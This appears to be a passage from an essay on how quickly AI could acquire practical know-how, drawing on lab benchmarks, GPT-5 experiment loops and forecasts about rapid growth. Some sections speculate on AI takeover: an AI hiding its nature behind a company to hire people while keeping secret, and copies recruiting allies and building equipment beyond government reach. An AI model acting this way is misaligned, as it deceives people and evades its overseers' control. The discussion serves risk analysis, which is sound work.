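Two 2026 benchmarks test whether AI can interpret the messier records of a biology laboratory. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces one of them, BioBasicsBench, which has 100 routine tasks based on raw data. OpenAI built it because earlier tests relied on images and charts chosen for publication, while daily laboratory work includes failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. Even a model trained on every published paper would have learned mostly from experiments that worked. Collins wanted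 scientists to report their failures for much the same reason.

The other benchmark, *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), tests how well AI agents decide what to do next. It took 20 decisions from the private records of drug discovery and genomics laboratories, gave five agents the evidence that existed at the time, and compared each agent's answer with what the laboratory decided. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. The agents were much better at identifying what a measurement was (47%) than at choosing or ranking options (21%). None met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

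Reilly and colleagues then gave GPT-6 Astra a one-sentence hint for each of five decisions that every agent had got wrong. The hints contained no new biology. One was to prioritize the experiment that could distinguish a cause from a bystander. With the hints, the model made the right decision all five times, so it apparently had the facts but had not weighed them correctly. A person new to a laboratory gets this sort of hint from a colleague.

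The five-out-of-five result with hints is weaker evidence than it looks, because the people who wrote the hints knew the answer and ran each task once. The benchmark also counts the laboratory's decision as correct, although another choice might have worked as well or better. And Reilly and colleagues work for Gamow Labs, which sells this kind of data. Still, the result suggests that AI could save the most time by choosing the right experiment first. An experiment can take weeks, while GPT-6 Astra spent a median of five minutes on each task, so thinking faster would save only a few minutes.

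Benchling, a laboratory software company, tests the related skill of finding out why a procedure failed. Its co-founder Singhal writes in *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?* that knowing biology and doing biology "are different things".

### Running its own experiments

When the records are not enough, an AI can propose experiments. In the work with Red Queen Bio, GPT-5 tried to improve a routine method for joining pieces of DNA and putting them into bacteria. It suggested eight to ten variations in each round, scientists carried them out, and the results went back to the model. People answered its questions but gave it no ideas. The final method produced 79 times as many correct copies as the original from the same amount of DNA.

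The five rounds of learning improved the joining step 2.6-fold, but most of that gain came from a single batch of 13 suggestions for the other step, which improved it 36-fold. The best suggestion included a handling step that biologists usually avoid because they consider the cells fragile. In this case the craft rule was too cautious, and a learner who had absorbed it from a mentor might never have tried that step.

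The Glasgow physicists would also have recognised a problem with the experiment. The scientists tested each variation only once at first, and when they repeated the eight best, many showed smaller effects. The model had based later rounds partly on lucky results. It needed to repeat a measurement before relying on it, though different instructions could have made it do so.

A robot then repeated some of the work. One of the new methods improved its results 2.1-fold, close to the 2.4-fold improvement people had got, but the robot produced only about a tenth as many bacterial colonies. OpenAI suggests that the robot needs better control of liquids and temperature and lacks some of the nuances of handling cells by hand. A robot that handles cells poorly may therefore be good enough for finding out which of two methods is better, even if it is not good enough for production.

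OpenAI has since connected GPT-5 directly to an automated laboratory at Ginkgo Bioworks. *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the system cut the cost of making a protein by 40%. The system was improving an established process and had a clear number to minimise, which is the easiest kind of problem for such a laboratory.

Automated laboratories in chemistry began earlier and have been very fast. *A mobile robotic chemist* (Burger et al., 2020) describes a robot that ran 688 experiments in eight days and found a catalyst mixture six times as active as the one it started with. In 2023 the A-Lab at Berkeley reported making 41 of 58 new materials in 17 days. Leeman and colleagues (2024) re-examined its data and concluded that it had made no new materials. They traced the mistaken claims largely to software that had misread the X-ray patterns that show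 what a sample contains. The robot had saved time at the bench, but the system could not yet interpret its own results reliably.

Experiments are a good way to work around missing know-how when trials are short, cheap and easy to score. They help much less with an organisation or a jet engine, where one trial can take months and be very expensive.

### Hiring people who already know

An AI with money could employ people who have the know-how. This has been the most reliable remedy. Hyundai, the Impossible Project and China's EUV programme all used it, and the makers of Stuxnet did too, if press reports are right. People will evidently sell valuable know-how, sometimes at considerable risk.

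In all these cases, people did the recruiting. An AI might find it harder to win trust, or it might hide that it was an AI and act through a company. Some work needs no persuasion, because a contract laboratory or machine shop will fill an ordinary order for anyone who pays. Red Queen Bio's scientists already did the bench work for GPT-5. Hiring trained people also avoids the main difficulty in Active Site's trial, where the models had to guide beginners who could not tell good advice from bad.

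Money cannot buy know-how that nobody has, such as the role of Fogbank's impurity, and it may buy only part of what is needed, as China has found with its recruits from ASML. Hired experts also work at human speed, and there may be very few of them. An AI that wanted secrecy would also risk being reported by anyone it hired.

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, think AI could make ordinary workers much more productive too. Workers would wear cameras and microphones, and an AI would watch and advise them. They estimate that better advice would double each worker's output, that better management would triple it, and that people who had lost office jobs would double the number of manual workers. Multiplied together, these gains would raise physical output about tenfold.

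The tripling is based on comparing the best-run firms with average ones, and GM's experience is a reason to doubt that it would happen quickly. An AI manager would be more consistent than GM's managers, but workers who wore microphones all day might trust it less. The paper's point that AI could advise everyone at once does fit the ultrasound studies, where instant guidance let beginners do a narrow job well.

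### Who expects a long delay

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the economy over decades. They separate progress in AI methods from the slower work of building products and changing how organisations use them. Factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electric motors, because owners had to rearrange their buildings and work to suit the motors.

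This view fits GM and the Barrow shipyard well, because new technology made things worse at both until people reorganised the work. It fits less well where a government gave a project top priority, as with the Liberty ships and the Soviet copy of the B-29. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly describe how cautious firms adopt a technology, so their timescale may be a poor guide to how quickly an actor that accepts waste and danger would adopt it.

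Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of Wired magazine, calls the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems quickly "thinkism." In a 2008 essay with that title, he argued that no amount of thought would reveal how cells age, because someone has to do experiments, and cells take time to live and die. The sapphire measurement and Fogbank support him, since in both cases able people could not get the answer from documents. But his argument does not establish how many experiments a better thinker would need, and GPT-5's best single improvement took one round of experiments.

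The economist Robin Hanson developed a different argument in a 2008 debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Hanson thinks most of the power to get things done comes from many small, specific pieces of knowledge spread across the economy. If so, no single project could outgrow the rest of the world by finding one brilliant idea. Chip production is good evidence for this view, since even ASML depends on what its suppliers and customers know. Work on robots is evidence against it, since Generalist's models did better at particular tasks after more general training. If experience in one job carries over to many others, a single company could gather it much faster than Hanson expects.

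*The Use of Knowledge in (AGI) Society* (Drago and Laine, 2025) applies a similar idea to people's place in an economy with advanced AI. It draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that central planners fail because the knowledge they need is scattered among individuals. Drago and Laine write that an AI would need "a camera on every corner" and a microphone on every person to collect it all. They hope people will stay economically important by keeping this local knowledge and using AI to build on it. But robot companies have already begun filming people at work, and they need recordings of a trade, not of everybody. Drago and Laine also concede in a footnote that an AI could take over the world without being able to run it well.

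### Who expects a short one

In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Kaj Sotala takes a position between the two camps. He accepts that experts need practice with good feedback, because expertise consists largely of learned patterns for recognizing what matters in a situation. But he thinks an AI could use those patterns better. People seem limited to imagining chains of events with about three causes and six steps, while computer models can handle thousands of variables. An AI could also follow several lines of thought at once and share findings between them. He concludes that rapid growth in real-world abilities "cannot be ruled out".

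The cases support both halves of this view. A mind that could track thousands of variables would greatly help a chip engineer, whose hundreds of operations can affect one another. It would have helped less with Fogbank, where no one had listed the important variable.

Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to need very little evidence. In *That Alien Message* (2008), he imagined a world of brilliant people who receive a few pictures from another universe, years apart. They think so much faster than the senders that they work out the senders' physics and gain power over them before the senders notice. He wrote that a superintelligence with a webcam might consider general relativity after three frames of a falling apple.

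The TEA laser suggests that Yudkowsky is partly right. The builders could have calculated from the textbook formula for inductance that the length of the wires mattered, but they did not think to apply it. A much better reasoner would probably have built the laser from the published papers. That reasoner might also have listed impurities as a possible reason for Fogbank's failure, but it would have needed samples and tests to find out which one mattered. Yudkowsky's argument is strongest where known physics determines the answer, and weaker where the answer depends on an accident of one factory's history.

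Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AIs no cleverer than people would still be dangerous, because a company that had trained one could run hundreds of millions of copies. These copies could earn money, recruit human allies and build up equipment in places that governments could not easily reach. Past cases support the part about recruiting, since hired experts have repeatedly shortened the learning period. They also suggest that extra thinkers add less and less once everyone is waiting for the same test. The copies would help most if they could spread out over thousands of different problems, each with its own equipment.

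Davidson and Hadshar make the most specific forecast. They expect robots to build factories that build more robots after the period of AI-directed human work. American manufacturers have about two dollars' worth of buildings and machines for every dollar of value they add in a year, so if factories made only more factories, they could double in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think capable AI management would reduce that to about one year. They expect each later doubling to be quicker as costs fall, until the number of robots doubles in days or weeks. They call the work a rough research note, and one passage gives the first doubling as "a few years".

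Other researchers at Forethought, the organisation that published the note, have reached similar conclusions. Damon Binder used tables of what each industry buys from the others to estimate how fast an economy could grow if labour were free. According to Forethought, he found the economy would double about once a year, even with heavy regulation. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* discusses the case for weekly doubling and the limits that natural resources might set.

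These estimates leave out much of the learning. Davidson and Hadshar start counting when AI can already control robots as well as people control their bodies, so the years robots need to acquire manual skill come before the first doubling. They acknowledge that data on physical tasks is expensive and that industry will speed up later than software. The figures for machines and output also come from established factories that have already removed most of their faults. An experienced company needed eight weeks to remove most of the defects from a new car line.

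Weekly doubling would leave no time for that, unless each new factory worked properly from the start, as Intel's later copies did. If robots could copy a working factory that closely, they would have to learn each process only once. But they would have to learn again whenever they changed the design, and the later doublings that Davidson and Hadshar describe depend on the designs getting better.
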